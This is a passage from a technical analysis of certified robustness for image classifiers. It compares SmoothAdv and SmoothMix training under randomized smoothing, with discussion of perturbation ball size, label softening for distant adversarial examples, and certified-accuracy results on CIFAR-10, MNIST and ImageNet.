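Whether a ball is too small for a given image depends on the training radius ε, the certified radius R, and the distance to the classifier's boundary, which can be larger than R. It also depends on the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. That distance is independent of the classifier.

The gap between the certified radius and the boundary matters here because the loss bound above is a worst case. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) studied how often this worst case can occur. They mostly analysed uniform noise, which is spread evenly over a ball around the image. Because this noise never samples outside the ball, the certificate is computed as if everything there belonged to another class. If that were true, slightly widening the noise would lower the top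 class's share of the vote. When they widened it by 0.05 for three CIFAR-10 networks, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. For those images, the true worst case must be milder than the one used to compute the certificate.

Their test shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. In their theoretical examples, which have cone-shaped boundaries, the gap widens with the curvature of the boundary and the number of dimensions. If something similar holds for the Gaussian noise used by the networks discussed here, the confidence at the edge of the ball will often be higher than the bound allows, and the search will find less than the table of losses suggests. This supports the objection, because an image can have more room around it than its certificate shows, and the ball can then be even smaller relative to the distance at which the classifier fails.

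Most CIFAR-10 images are still not very far from the decision boundary. Jeong and colleagues attacked a network smoothed at σ = 0.5 and measured its average confidence in the correct class. This fell from 66% on the original images to 24% at the points the attack found within a distance of 2.0, and to 11% within 4.0. The 24% average implies that at least half of the images lacked a majority for the correct class at the points found within 2.0.

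We know less about perturbations that really change an image's class. Jeong and colleagues show two CIFAR-10 images perturbed by a search with no explicit distance limit. One has visibly turned into another class, and the other has lost some of its identifying features. Jeong and colleagues argue that the classifier is right to have low confidence in the original class for such images. That seems reasonable, but two images are too few to establish how far an image typically has to move before its class changes.

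Turning an MNIST 7 into a 1 requires erasing its horizontal bar. If the bar consists of about twenty white pixels, the perturbation has a size of roughly √20, or about 4.5. Some digits will be closer to another class, but for a clearly written 7, a ball of radius 1.0 probably stops well short of any point where the label should change.

A large certified radius doesn't show this by itself. A classifier that returned "7" for every image would have an unlimited certified radius around every 7, even in the direction that turns the 7 into a 1. The radius describes the classifier, but whether training should extend it further depends on the image. The objection is therefore most convincing for images that are certified beyond ε and far from any real change of class. Jeong and colleagues' tables can be used to identify images certified beyond ε, but not to tell which of them are far from a real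 change of class.

### Images for which the ball is too large

The same fixed ball can also be too large. For the SmoothAdv network on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, about 66% of test images do not have a certified radius above the training radius. The classifier gets roughly half of these wrong or abstains on them. On ImageNet, 57% of images do not reach the training radius. MNIST is the only one of the three datasets where the mismatch that Jeong and colleagues describe, a certified radius above the training radius, is clearly more common.

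An image's certified radius can fall short of ε even when the ball is not too large for that image. The certificate may be loose, or the network may need more training, in which case a demanding ball is desirable. The ball is too large if it extends past the distance at which the image's true class changes, or if the network can keep the label constant that far only by misclassifying other images. The tables do not distinguish these cases.

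When all images share the same ball, though, the difficult ones near the boundary have the greater influence on training. At σ = 0.5, an image with a confidence of 0.6 has a certified radius of 0.13. If the boundary is flat, the worst point within a distance of 1.0 has a confidence of 0.04 and a loss of 3.2. For an image with a confidence of 0.99, the highest possible loss in the same ball is 0.47.

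Jeong and colleagues' argument, as worded, supports a longer search only for images certified beyond ε, not for those the classifier barely gets right. They also say that robustness should be set for each sample in light of nearby inputs, which would allow a smaller radius for some images as well as a larger one for others, and other researchers have chosen a radius for each image. But removing the limit for every image is a different remedy, and it needs some other protection for the difficult ones.

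### A larger ball for every image

The simplest reply to the objection is to use a larger fixed ball. As the earlier comparison of training radii showed, this usually raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers it at small ones. Salman and colleagues also ran the comparison with eight noise samples, the number used for the CIFAR-10 networks counted above. In those runs, the effect of enlarging the ball depends strongly on the noise level.

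At σ = 1.0, doubling ε from 1.0 to 2.0 lowers plain accuracy from 50% to 46% but raises certified accuracy at every radius from 0.5 upwards, including from 10% to 15% at radius 2.25. That is a good trade for anyone who cares about large radii. At σ = 0.25, the same change lowers plain accuracy from 74% to 61% and doesn't help at any radius. The result at σ = 0.5 lies in between, with plain accuracy falling from 62% to 57% and certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rising from 14% to 22%. (The runs at σ = 0.5 used two attack steps and the others ten, because the ten-step run at σ = 0.5 and ε = 2.0 failed.)

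The gains at large radii support Jeong and colleagues, because a ball twice as large would not have helped if a ball of radius 1.0 had contained everything worth learning. The gains also show that training can reach some of what lies beyond the original ball by tuning ε, without removing the limit. A fair test of unrestricted search should therefore compare it with the best fixed ball at each noise level, not only with ε = 1.0.

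A larger ball is an incomplete answer because it gives the easy image the stronger signal it was missing but adds even more loss to the difficult one. For the same two images at σ = 0.5, again with a flat boundary, doubling ε from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the worst loss from 0.47 to 3.1 for the easy image, which has a confidence of 0.99, and from 3.2 to 9.3 for the difficult image, which has a confidence of 0.6.

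Because of the sampling cap, the situation that Jeong and colleagues object to does not appear in the measurements at ε = 2.0, but the network classifies fewer images correctly. A larger ball can also let the search return misclassified points. If an image has a certified radius of 1.16, the classifier still labels every point within 1.0 of it correctly. Within 2.0, the search may cross the decision boundary, and SmoothAdv will train on whatever point it finds there, using the original label even if the picture no longer shows the original class.

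## Which label a distant adversarial example should carry

SmoothAdv keeps the original label, which is harmless in a small ball because the picture has hardly changed. A distant example may show a different class or nothing recognisable, and the original label then teaches the network a mistake. Training on more distant examples therefore requires deciding how to label them.

### Where the original label stops being true

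Most adversarial examples change a classifier's answer while people still see the original class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite failure, called an invariance-based adversarial example, in which a perturbation changes the class people see but not the classifier's answer.

In their analysis, every fixed ball allows one failure or the other, because pixel distance matches human perception poorly. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest one that people would put in another class. Some images farther than ε* from the original still plainly show its class. A classifier stable only up to ε* can misclassify those images, while one stable beyond ε* must misclassify the nearest image that people would put in another class. For one ImageNet photograph, a perturbation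 of L2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble it. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 88% when one of the researchers edited digits by hand under the same limit.

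An earlier defence was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any perturbation of this size. On the 100 automatic examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label, which people judged wrong for many of these images.

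The certificates of smoothed classifiers do not extend that far. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.4 gives an L2 size of 11.2, whereas sampling caps the certified radius at 3.8 even at σ = 1.0. A version of the attack that limits the number of changed pixels comes closer. Its successful examples changed a median of 25 pixels, an L2 distance of at most 5. On the examples that people relabelled, an undefended network matched people's labels 80% of the time, but a network adversarially trained in an L2 ball of radius 2 matched them only 27% of the time. These perturbations were larger than the ball, so the training seems to have made the network insensitive to meaningful changes well beyond its training radius.

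On CIFAR-10, images can stop fitting their labels at shorter distances. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their most robust network by changing each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their label. Every such perturbation has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so all of them lie inside SmoothAdv's largest CIFAR-10 ball, which has a radius of 2.0. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, had treated changes of 8 steps as imperceptible based on example pictures, which are weaker evidence than even a small study with people. For some CIFAR-10 images, then, the original label is probably already wrong inside the fixed balls that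 researchers use.

### Why distant examples disrupt training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, show the problem using an example with only two possible images, a cat and a dog, that lie exactly ε apart. Suppose the cat makes up 30% of the data. The attack turns each image into the other but keeps the original label. If half of the training examples are clean and half adversarial, 70% of the labels at each image are "dog". The network does best by answering "dog" for both images, which gets 30% of the data wrong, although the task is trivial without the attack.

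Real images of different classes rarely lie this close together, but large balls cause similar trouble. Addepalli and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 8 steps to 16. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 81% to 65%, and even accuracy under attacks limited to 8 steps fell by 2 points. In one example, a frog attacked at the larger limit looks partly like a deer, but the network is trained to label it a frog.

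Wrong labels may also do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in video, argues that the attack widens the gap between a mislabelled example and its label. For instance, if a normal clip is labelled as an anomaly, the attack exaggerates its normal features, and with enough such labels training may never converge.

One response is to keep the original label but choose milder examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, observed that a full-strength attack moves images across the decision boundary and among the natural images of other classes, so the classes mix inside the network. Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops the search as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. If the network never misclassifies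 it, the search runs to the end as usual.

Friendly training on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16 steps gave 87.0% plain accuracy and 49.9% under an attack of 8 steps, compared with published figures of 87.3% and 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Addepalli and colleagues later compared the two methods on a smaller network with stronger attacks. At a training limit of 16 steps, friendly training kept 75% plain accuracy, against 65% for ordinary training, and was about a point better under attacks of 8 steps. Under attacks of 16 steps it was worse, at 23% against 27%. Training on milder examples seems to protect plain accuracy but make the network somewhat less robust to large perturbations.

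Friendly training mainly helps with difficult images, for which a fixed ball is too large. If the smoothed classifier certifies an image beyond ε, the search never finds a misclassified point and so never stops early. Friendly training therefore doesn't help with the images that prompted Jeong and colleagues' objection unless the ball also grows.

### Labels that fade with distance

Stutz and colleagues change the label instead. Their confidence-calibrated adversarial training blends the original label with the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. For a perturbation δ, the label is

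λ × (original label) + (1 − λ) × (uniform distribution), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

Here ‖δ‖ is the largest change in any pixel value, and ρ, which they set to 10, controls how quickly the label fades. With ten classes, the label gives the original class a probability of 0.41 at a tenth of the training radius and 0.20 at a fifth. At half the radius it is almost uniform. They hope the network will also have low confidence at points beyond the ball. At test time the network rejects any input on which its confidence falls below a threshold, chosen so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass.

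The uniform label removes the conflict in the two-image example. The adversarial examples at the cat image now favour neither class, so the clean label determines the prediction. The error rates on real images are below, as percentages of the inputs that the network does not reject. Both methods trained on half clean and half adversarial examples, using only the attacks marked "seen".

| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
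|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel up to 0.3 (seen) | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| MNIST, each pixel up to 0.4 | 100.0 | 11.9 |
| MNIST, L2 size up to 3 | 81.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, each value up to 0.03 (seen) | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, each value up to 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 size up to 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |

The fading label does slightly worse on the attacks seen in training and much better on most of the others. On CIFAR-10 it barely helps when the per-value limit doubles, so the low confidence doesn't always extend to larger perturbations. The gains also depend on rejecting inputs, and certified accuracy counts a rejected input as a failure.

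*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) fades the label more slowly and trains on points beyond the ball. The method finds an adversarial perturbation δ in the usual way and extends it to a far point x + γδ. It then picks a random point on the line between x and the far point and mixes the labels of the two endpoints in the same proportion. On CIFAR-10, Lee et al. set γ to 2 and gave the original class a probability of 0.1 at the far point, which makes the label there uniform over the ten classes. If δ reaches the edge of the ball, the label at the edge still gives the original class a probability of 0.55.

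This raised plain accuracy from 87% to 93%, and accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack from 46% to 58%. Some of the gain does not depend on distance, since giving every adversarial example the same softened label, with 0.8 on the original class, already reached 51% under that attack. Under an attack with a different loss, vertex mixup led the constant label by only 3 points, 53.6% to 50.6%. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may not withstand attacks unlike those it trained on.

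Another of their experiments casts more doubt on the idea that labels help by tracking what the picture shows. They combined vertex mixup with a method that generates more varied adversarial examples. When the probability of the original class fell from 0.5 at the image to 0.3 at the far point, accuracy under the 20-step attack was 58%. When it rose from 0.5 to 0.7, accuracy was 82%. If the labels helped by reflecting how the original class fades from the picture, the rising probability should not have done better. Either the labels help in some other way or the attack was too weak against the network trained with the rising probability. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves that soft labels lower a bound on how sharply the adversarial loss can change, whether or not they describe the image. A gain from soft labels is therefore weak evidence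 that the original labels were wrong.

### A digit that changes class and an object that disappears

An attack might erase the bar of a 7 until people read it as a 1, and another might blur a frog into its background until nobody can tell what the picture shows.

The original label is wrong for both images. The 7 that now looks like a 1 conflicts with the real 1s in the training set, which lowers accuracy. Few training images, if any, contradict the "frog" label on the image that has become a blur, so the network can learn to answer "frog" for a blur without losing test accuracy, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

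The uniform label is right for the frog but wrong for the digit, which people confidently read as a 1. Even for the digit, it does less damage than the original label. In the worst case, the altered 7 is identical to a real 1 that appears equally often in training. The average label then gives "1" a probability of 0.55 and every other digit 0.05. The classifier still answers correctly, but if its votes split in the same proportions, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is only 0.06. As in the two-image example, removing the conflict over the answer does not restore the radius.

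A fading label is right only if the image loses its class at the rate the formula assumes. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images change class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones, so no single rate suits every image. With ρ = 10, the formula also fades the label much faster than people see the class fade. On MNIST, it more than halves the probability of the original class when no pixel has changed by more than 0.03.

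None of these options ever labels the altered 7 as a 1. Addepalli and colleagues tried one that can. For large perturbations, they blend the network's prediction on the clean image with its prediction on a more strongly perturbed version, as a stand-in for human judgement. This works for the digit if the network recognises the 1, but for the frog it teaches the network to repeat its existing guess. Compared with using the clean prediction alone, the blend had small effects on CIFAR-10. It raised plain accuracy from 79.3% to 80.2% and accuracy under attacks of 8 steps from 50.6% to 51.4%, but lowered accuracy under attacks of 16 steps from 23.7% to 22.7%.

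### What changes with a smoothed classifier

A distant adversarial example for an ordinary network often still shows its original class, because following the gradient towards another class mostly adds noise to the image. A uniform label would therefore be wrong however far the search goes. With an adversarially trained network, the same procedure adds recognisable features of the other class, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients.

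In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that smoothed classifiers also have perceptually aligned gradients. They took an ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise, smoothed it at σ = 0.5 and searched within an L2 distance of 40 for images that the smoothed network assigned to a chosen class. The resulting images resembled that class, though those synthesised from random starting points often lacked overall coherence. With more noise, the images tended to show a single object instead of scattered features. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) partially explains this with a theorem showing that Gaussian training itself includes an objective that aligns gradients.

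This makes the search better at finding images that no longer belong to their original class. But Kaur and colleagues judged their images by eye, at a distance ten times SmoothAdv's largest ImageNet training radius. They also raised the network's raw score for a chosen class, because this gave more convincing images than the usual loss. An attack that only lowers the probability of the correct class may do less to change what the image shows.

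The best measurements with people come from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), which generated perturbations using adversarially trained networks without smoothing. Online volunteers saw each perturbed ImageNet photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. At an L2 size of 30, about 90% of the answers did not name the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, 60% of the answers named it. Perturbations from a normally trained network had almost no effect.

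At that distance, the original label is clearly wrong for most images, but the uniform label is also wrong for many, since people see a definite new animal. The volunteers could not answer "none of these", so the experiment did not measure how many images had lost their class without gaining another. It took about twice the perturbation to change people's answers as often as the networks', so an image that has just crossed the classifier's boundary will often still look like its original class.

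The classifier's confidence isn't enough to determine the label either. In both of Jeong and colleagues' example images, the classifier becomes confident of a wrong class, but only one image has visibly changed into another class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) suggests that even this distinction is a matter of degree, with adversarial examples ranging from those that exploit flaws in a network to those that use real features of the data.

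Smoothing also limits how quickly a label can fade, because the inequality behind the certified radius keeps the soft-smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class from dropping abruptly. Suppose there are ten classes, σ is 0.5 and the network fits a uniform label exactly at distance d. Its probability for the correct class at the image itself can then be at most Φ(d/σ − 1.28). That is 39% for a distance of 0.5, 76% for 1.0 and 99.7% for 2.0. A uniform label placed too close to an image therefore makes it impossible to classify the image confidently, whatever the picture at that point shows. (Vote shares can be higher than these average probabilities.)

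The formula with ρ = 10 would fail badly here. If it used L2 distance and a training radius of 1.0, fitting its label at a distance of 0.2 would limit the probability at the image to 33%. A label that fades linearly to uniform at a distance of 2.0 would allow about 96%. SmoothMix also fades the label linearly towards uniform, but it trains only on the nearer half of the line from the image to the adversarial example.

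## SmoothMix and its results

SmoothMix uses SmoothAdv's gradient search without the projection, so the search can leave the ball. It then trains the network to become gradually less certain along the line from the image to the point the search found. Jeong and colleagues motivate this design by measuring how confident smoothed classifiers are in their mistakes.

### Confident mistakes far from the image

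Jeong and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 and saw its confidence in the correct class fall. They also recorded which classes received the votes. The table gives average vote shares, in per cent, at the points the attack found in balls of increasing radius.

| Class | Original image | Within 1.0 | Within 2.0 | Within 3.0 | Within 4.0 | Within 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
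| Correct class | 66.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Most popular wrong class | 24.2 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

In the largest ball, the top wrong class gets 82% of the votes and the correct class 11%, which leaves 7% for the other eight classes. So nearly all the votes that the correct class loses go to a single other class. Jeong and colleagues call this over-confidence, and observe that the classifier is usually more confident at the adversarial points than at the original images. That contrast is a little smaller than it looks in the table, because the 66% is the share for the correct class and includes images that the classifier gets wrong. Whichever class comes first on an original image gets, on average, between 66% and 91% of the votes.

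Confidence in a wrong answer matters because two certified balls with different answers cannot overlap. Suppose the smoothed classifier gets an image x right with certified radius R(x), and gives a different answer at a point x̃ with certified radius R(x̃). A point inside both balls would need to have both answers. If D is the distance between x and x̃, then R(x) + R(x̃) can be at most D, and so

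R(x) ≤ D − R(x̃).

If σ = 0.5 and the classifier predicts a wrong class with a confidence of 0.98 at a point x̃ that is 2.0 away from x, the certified radius at x̃ is 0.5 × 2.05, or 1.03. The radius at x can then be at most 0.97, and training cannot raise it further without changing the votes at x̃. If those votes were spread evenly over the ten classes, the nine wrong classes would have 90% between them, and the limit at x would rise to 1.36.

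SmoothMix is meant to move some of this room from x̃ to x. That seems reasonable if x̃ no longer shows anything recognisable. But if x̃ clearly shows another class, the classifier should be confident there, and the room should not be moved.

The inequality tightly limits the certified radius at x only when x̃ is fairly close, though. To keep that radius below 1.0, a wrong answer at distance 2.0 needs a confidence of at least 0.977. At distance 3.0 it needs 0.99997, and at distance 5.0 it must be within one part in a quadrillion of certainty. An off-class confidence of 82% at distance 5.0 therefore can't explain why any image has a small certified radius. Even at distance 2.0, the average confidence of 59.5% corresponds to a radius of only 0.12, which allows x a radius of up to 1.88, almost the most that sampling can certify at this noise level. Some individual points will be far more confident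 than the average, but the table doesn't show how many. Jeong and colleagues present the link between over-confidence and small certified radii as a hypothesis, and most of the support for it comes from the performance of the method they built on it.

### One training step

For a training image x with label y, SmoothMix works as follows:

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise at noise level σ, and a mixing ratio λ between 0 and 1/2, with all values equally likely.
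2. Starting from x, take T steps along the gradient of the loss that SmoothAdv attacks. Each step has length α, however large or small the gradient is. Call the final point x̃.
3. Mix the two images: x_mix = (1 − λ) x + λ x̃.
4. Mix the labels in the same proportion: y_mix = (1 − λ) F̂(x) + λ/C. Here F̂(x) is the soft-smoothed classifier's own prediction at x, and λ/C adds the same amount to each of the C classes.
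5. Train the network on noisy copies of x with the true label y, and on noisy copies of x_mix with the label y_mix. The total loss is L_nat + η L_mix, where L_nat is the loss of Gaussian training, L_mix is the loss on the mixed inputs and η sets the weight between them.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the search takes four steps of length 1.0. If they all point the same way, x̃ lies 4.0 from x. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at x, and λ is 0.3. The mixed input then lies 1.2 from x, and its label gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. SmoothMix caps λ at 1/2 because x̃ may clearly show some class, and training the network to give every class equal probability there could do harm.

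SmoothMix's search has a limit, although Jeong and colleagues call it unrestricted. Their formal objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance from x. They omit this penalty in practice because, they argue, a finite number of steps also limits the distance, as T steps of length α cannot travel farther than α × T. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they set this product to 8σ, so that it scales with the noise level as the sampling cap on certified radii does. The limit is the same for every image, so SmoothMix in effect replaces SmoothAdv's ball of radius 1.0 with a ball of radius 8σ and trains on points in its inner half.

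| Noise level σ | Farthest the search can go | Farthest mixed input | Average mixed input, at most | SmoothAdv's training radius in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At σ = 0.25, this basic version of SmoothMix never trains on a point outside the ball that SmoothAdv uses. At σ = 0.5, at least half of its mixed inputs lie inside that ball. The farthest mixed inputs, at 4σ, are just beyond 3.8σ, the largest radius that sampling can certify.

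The labels on the mixed inputs are also more conventional than the discussion of over-confidence suggests, because blending a prediction with the uniform distribution shrinks the differences between the classes without changing their order. A network that fitted these labels on every noisy copy would still predict its original class at every mixed input, out to a distance of 2.0 at σ = 0.5. Certification counts these predictions, so in this respect SmoothMix resembles adversarial training over a longer distance, with softer labels farther out.

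Using the network's own prediction matters for difficult images. If the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.4 at x, the label halfway to x̃ gives that class 0.25. SmoothAdv would train the network towards a probability of 1 at the worst point it found within 1.0 of x. Enlarging a fixed ball harms images like this most, and SmoothMix avoids this. But if the network is wrong about x, the mixed label repeats the mistake, and only the ordinary loss L_nat counteracts it.

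For images the network is sure about, the softened labels conflict with the ordinary loss. Smoothing limits how quickly the probability of a class can change with distance, so with ten classes and a search that ends at 8σ, a network that fitted the mixed labels exactly could give the correct class an average probability of at most about 95% at the image itself. (Near the image, the label for a class with probability p falls by (p − 0.1)/(8σ) per unit of distance, while the probability can fall by at most h/σ, where h is the height of the standard normal curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The two rates are equal at p ≈ 0.95.) The ordinary loss is lowest at 100%, so training presumably settles on a compromise.

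SmoothMix has one optional addition, the one-step adversary. It replaces x with the point reached after the first step of the search, and trains on noisy copies of that point with the true label y. This needs no extra computation, because the search has already found the point. The first step has length α, so on CIFAR-10 the point lies exactly 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0 from the image at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. The addition is therefore a one-step version of SmoothAdv with a fixed training radius, and at σ = 0.5 this radius equals that of the SmoothAdv networks in the comparison. SmoothMix then mixes along a line that starts from the moved point, so at σ = 0.5 the mixed inputs can lie up to 2.5 from the image instead of 2.0.

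SmoothMix takes much less computation to train than SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10. With four steps and two noise samples, it needs 8 gradient computations per image for the search and 4 for training, while the SmoothAdv networks in the comparison needed 88. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, with eight steps and four samples, the two methods need nearly the same amount of computation.

### CIFAR-10

These are Jeong and colleagues' results at σ = 0.5. All figures except the ACR are percentages of test images. Consistency, an earlier method by two of SmoothMix's authors, penalises disagreement between the network's predictions on different noisy copies of an image.

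| Training | ACR | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 12.9 |
| Consistency | 0.720 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 16.1 |
| SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
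| SmoothMix with one-step adversary | 0.737 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 |

The basic version gives the cleanest comparison with SmoothAdv, because it uses no adversarial examples with the original label. Its plain accuracy is almost the same as SmoothAdv's, and it does slightly worse at radii up to 0.75. It is slightly ahead at 1.0, and the lead grows to about 5 points at 1.75. One would expect this pattern if SmoothMix mainly helps images that SmoothAdv already certifies beyond its perturbation ball.

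The one-step adversary raises certified accuracy at every radius from 0.5 upwards and lowers plain accuracy by 3 points. It accounts for 0.022 of SmoothMix's 0.053 lead in ACR over SmoothAdv. Without it, SmoothMix would not have the highest ACR at this noise level, because Consistency, which performs no adversarial search, reaches 0.720.

The ACR at all three noise levels is below. MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, maximises an approximation of the certified radius.

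| Noise level σ | Gaussian | SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | MACER | Consistency | SmoothMix | SmoothMix with one-step adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.552 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| 1.0 | 0.542 | 0.660 | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.773 |

At σ = 0.25, basic SmoothMix and Consistency are effectively tied, as each CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single training run. SmoothMix's small lead over SmoothAdv comes from the lower radii. Its plain accuracy is 77.1%, compared with SmoothAdv's 73.4%, but SmoothAdv is slightly ahead at radius 0.75. The mixed inputs at this noise level all lie within 1.0 of the image, so more distant examples can't explain the lead. It more likely comes from the softer labels.

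At σ = 1.0, SmoothMix leads SmoothAdv by much more, but the one-step adversary also contributes much more. The basic version trails both methods that don't use adversarial search. Adding the one-step adversary, which lies 2.0 from the image at this noise level, raises the ACR from 0.725 to 0.773 and puts SmoothMix ahead.

Sun and colleagues list SmoothMix among seven methods whose authors claimed the state of the art on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. In *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin later proposed a method that surpassed SmoothMix's ACR. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.76 for the later method and 0.74 for SmoothMix.

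### SmoothAdv with a larger ball

Jeong and colleagues ran SmoothAdv only at ε = 1.0, using networks released by Salman and colleagues. The table compares SmoothMix with Salman and colleagues' own runs, which used a larger ball and eight noise samples. Values are in per cent.

| Noise level | Training | Plain accuracy | Radius above 1.0 | Radius above 1.75 | Radius above 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
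| σ = 0.5 | SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 57 | 38 | 22 | – |
| σ = 0.5 | SmoothMix with one-step adversary | 62 | 37 | 20 | – |
| σ = 1.0 | SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 46 | – | – | 15 |
| σ = 1.0 | SmoothMix with one-step adversary | 45 | 30 | 20 | 15 |

Most of SmoothMix's advantage at large certified radii disappears when SmoothAdv uses a training radius of 2.0. At σ = 1.0, the two methods are then level on both measures that can be compared. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv certifies slightly more images at large radii, but its plain accuracy is 5 points lower.

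One can also compare the best result at each radius from any network trained with either method.

| Radius | Best SmoothAdv network | Best SmoothMix network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 37 |
| 1.25 | 33 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 26 |
| 1.75 | 24 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 17 |
| 2.25 | 16 | 15 |

SmoothAdv matches or beats SmoothMix at every radius. The comparison favours SmoothAdv, because Salman and colleagues could choose from hundreds of networks, whereas Jeong and colleagues report six for SmoothMix on CIFAR-10. Jeong and colleagues also trained nothing at σ = 0.12, which probably explains the gap at radius 0.25. SmoothMix has the advantage of getting close with a single recipe and about a seventh of the gradient computations of a SmoothAdv run with ten steps and eight samples. The results show that ε = 1.0 was a poor choice for large radii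 at the higher noise levels, not that fixed balls in general limit certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST should suit SmoothMix best, since most of its images have certified radii above 1.0 at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. Jeong and colleagues tried two weights for the mixing loss. The results at σ = 1.0 follow, again as percentages except for the ACR.

| Training | ACR | Plain accuracy | Radius above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 | Above 2.5 | Above 2.75 |
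|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 1.779 | 95.8 | 80.8 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| SmoothMix, η = 1 | 1.788 | 95.5 | 80.6 | 64.3 | 43.2 | 23.9 | 14.1 |
| SmoothMix, η = 1, one-step adversary | 1.816 | 94.7 | 79.4 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| SmoothMix, η = 5 | 1.820 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 44.8 | 28.9 | 21.5 |
| SmoothMix, η = 5, one-step adversary | 1.823 | 93.3 | 77.5 | 62.7 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 22.4 |

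With η = 5, SmoothMix nearly doubles the share of images certified at radii above 2.75. It uses no adversarial examples that carry the original label, so the short-range adversary isn't needed for this gain. Over five training runs, the standard deviation of the ACR is about 0.002, so the 0.04 lead over SmoothAdv is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The lead comes entirely from radii of 2.0 and above. At radius 1.0, SmoothMix with η = 5 is 3 points behind, and it misclassifies or abstains on 6.3% of the test images, compared with 4.2% for SmoothAdv. Jeong and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small compared with that of other methods. That is a fair comparison with MACER, which has a plain accuracy of 91.6% and an ACR of only 1.598, but less so with SmoothAdv. They did not train SmoothAdv with a larger ball on MNIST, so these results don't show whether ε = 2.0 would have produced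 the same trade-off.

At σ = 0.5, SmoothMix's lead almost vanishes, even though SmoothAdv certifies 93% of MNIST images at radii beyond its perturbation ball. SmoothMix's best ACR is 1.694 and SmoothAdv's is 1.687, a difference of only 0.4%, though the repeated runs suggest it is real. The sampling cap of 1.9 probably explains much of why the gap is so small, since SmoothAdv's average is already close to the cap and further robustness would barely raise it. At σ = 0.25, where the cap is 0.95, the ACRs are 0.933 and 0.932.

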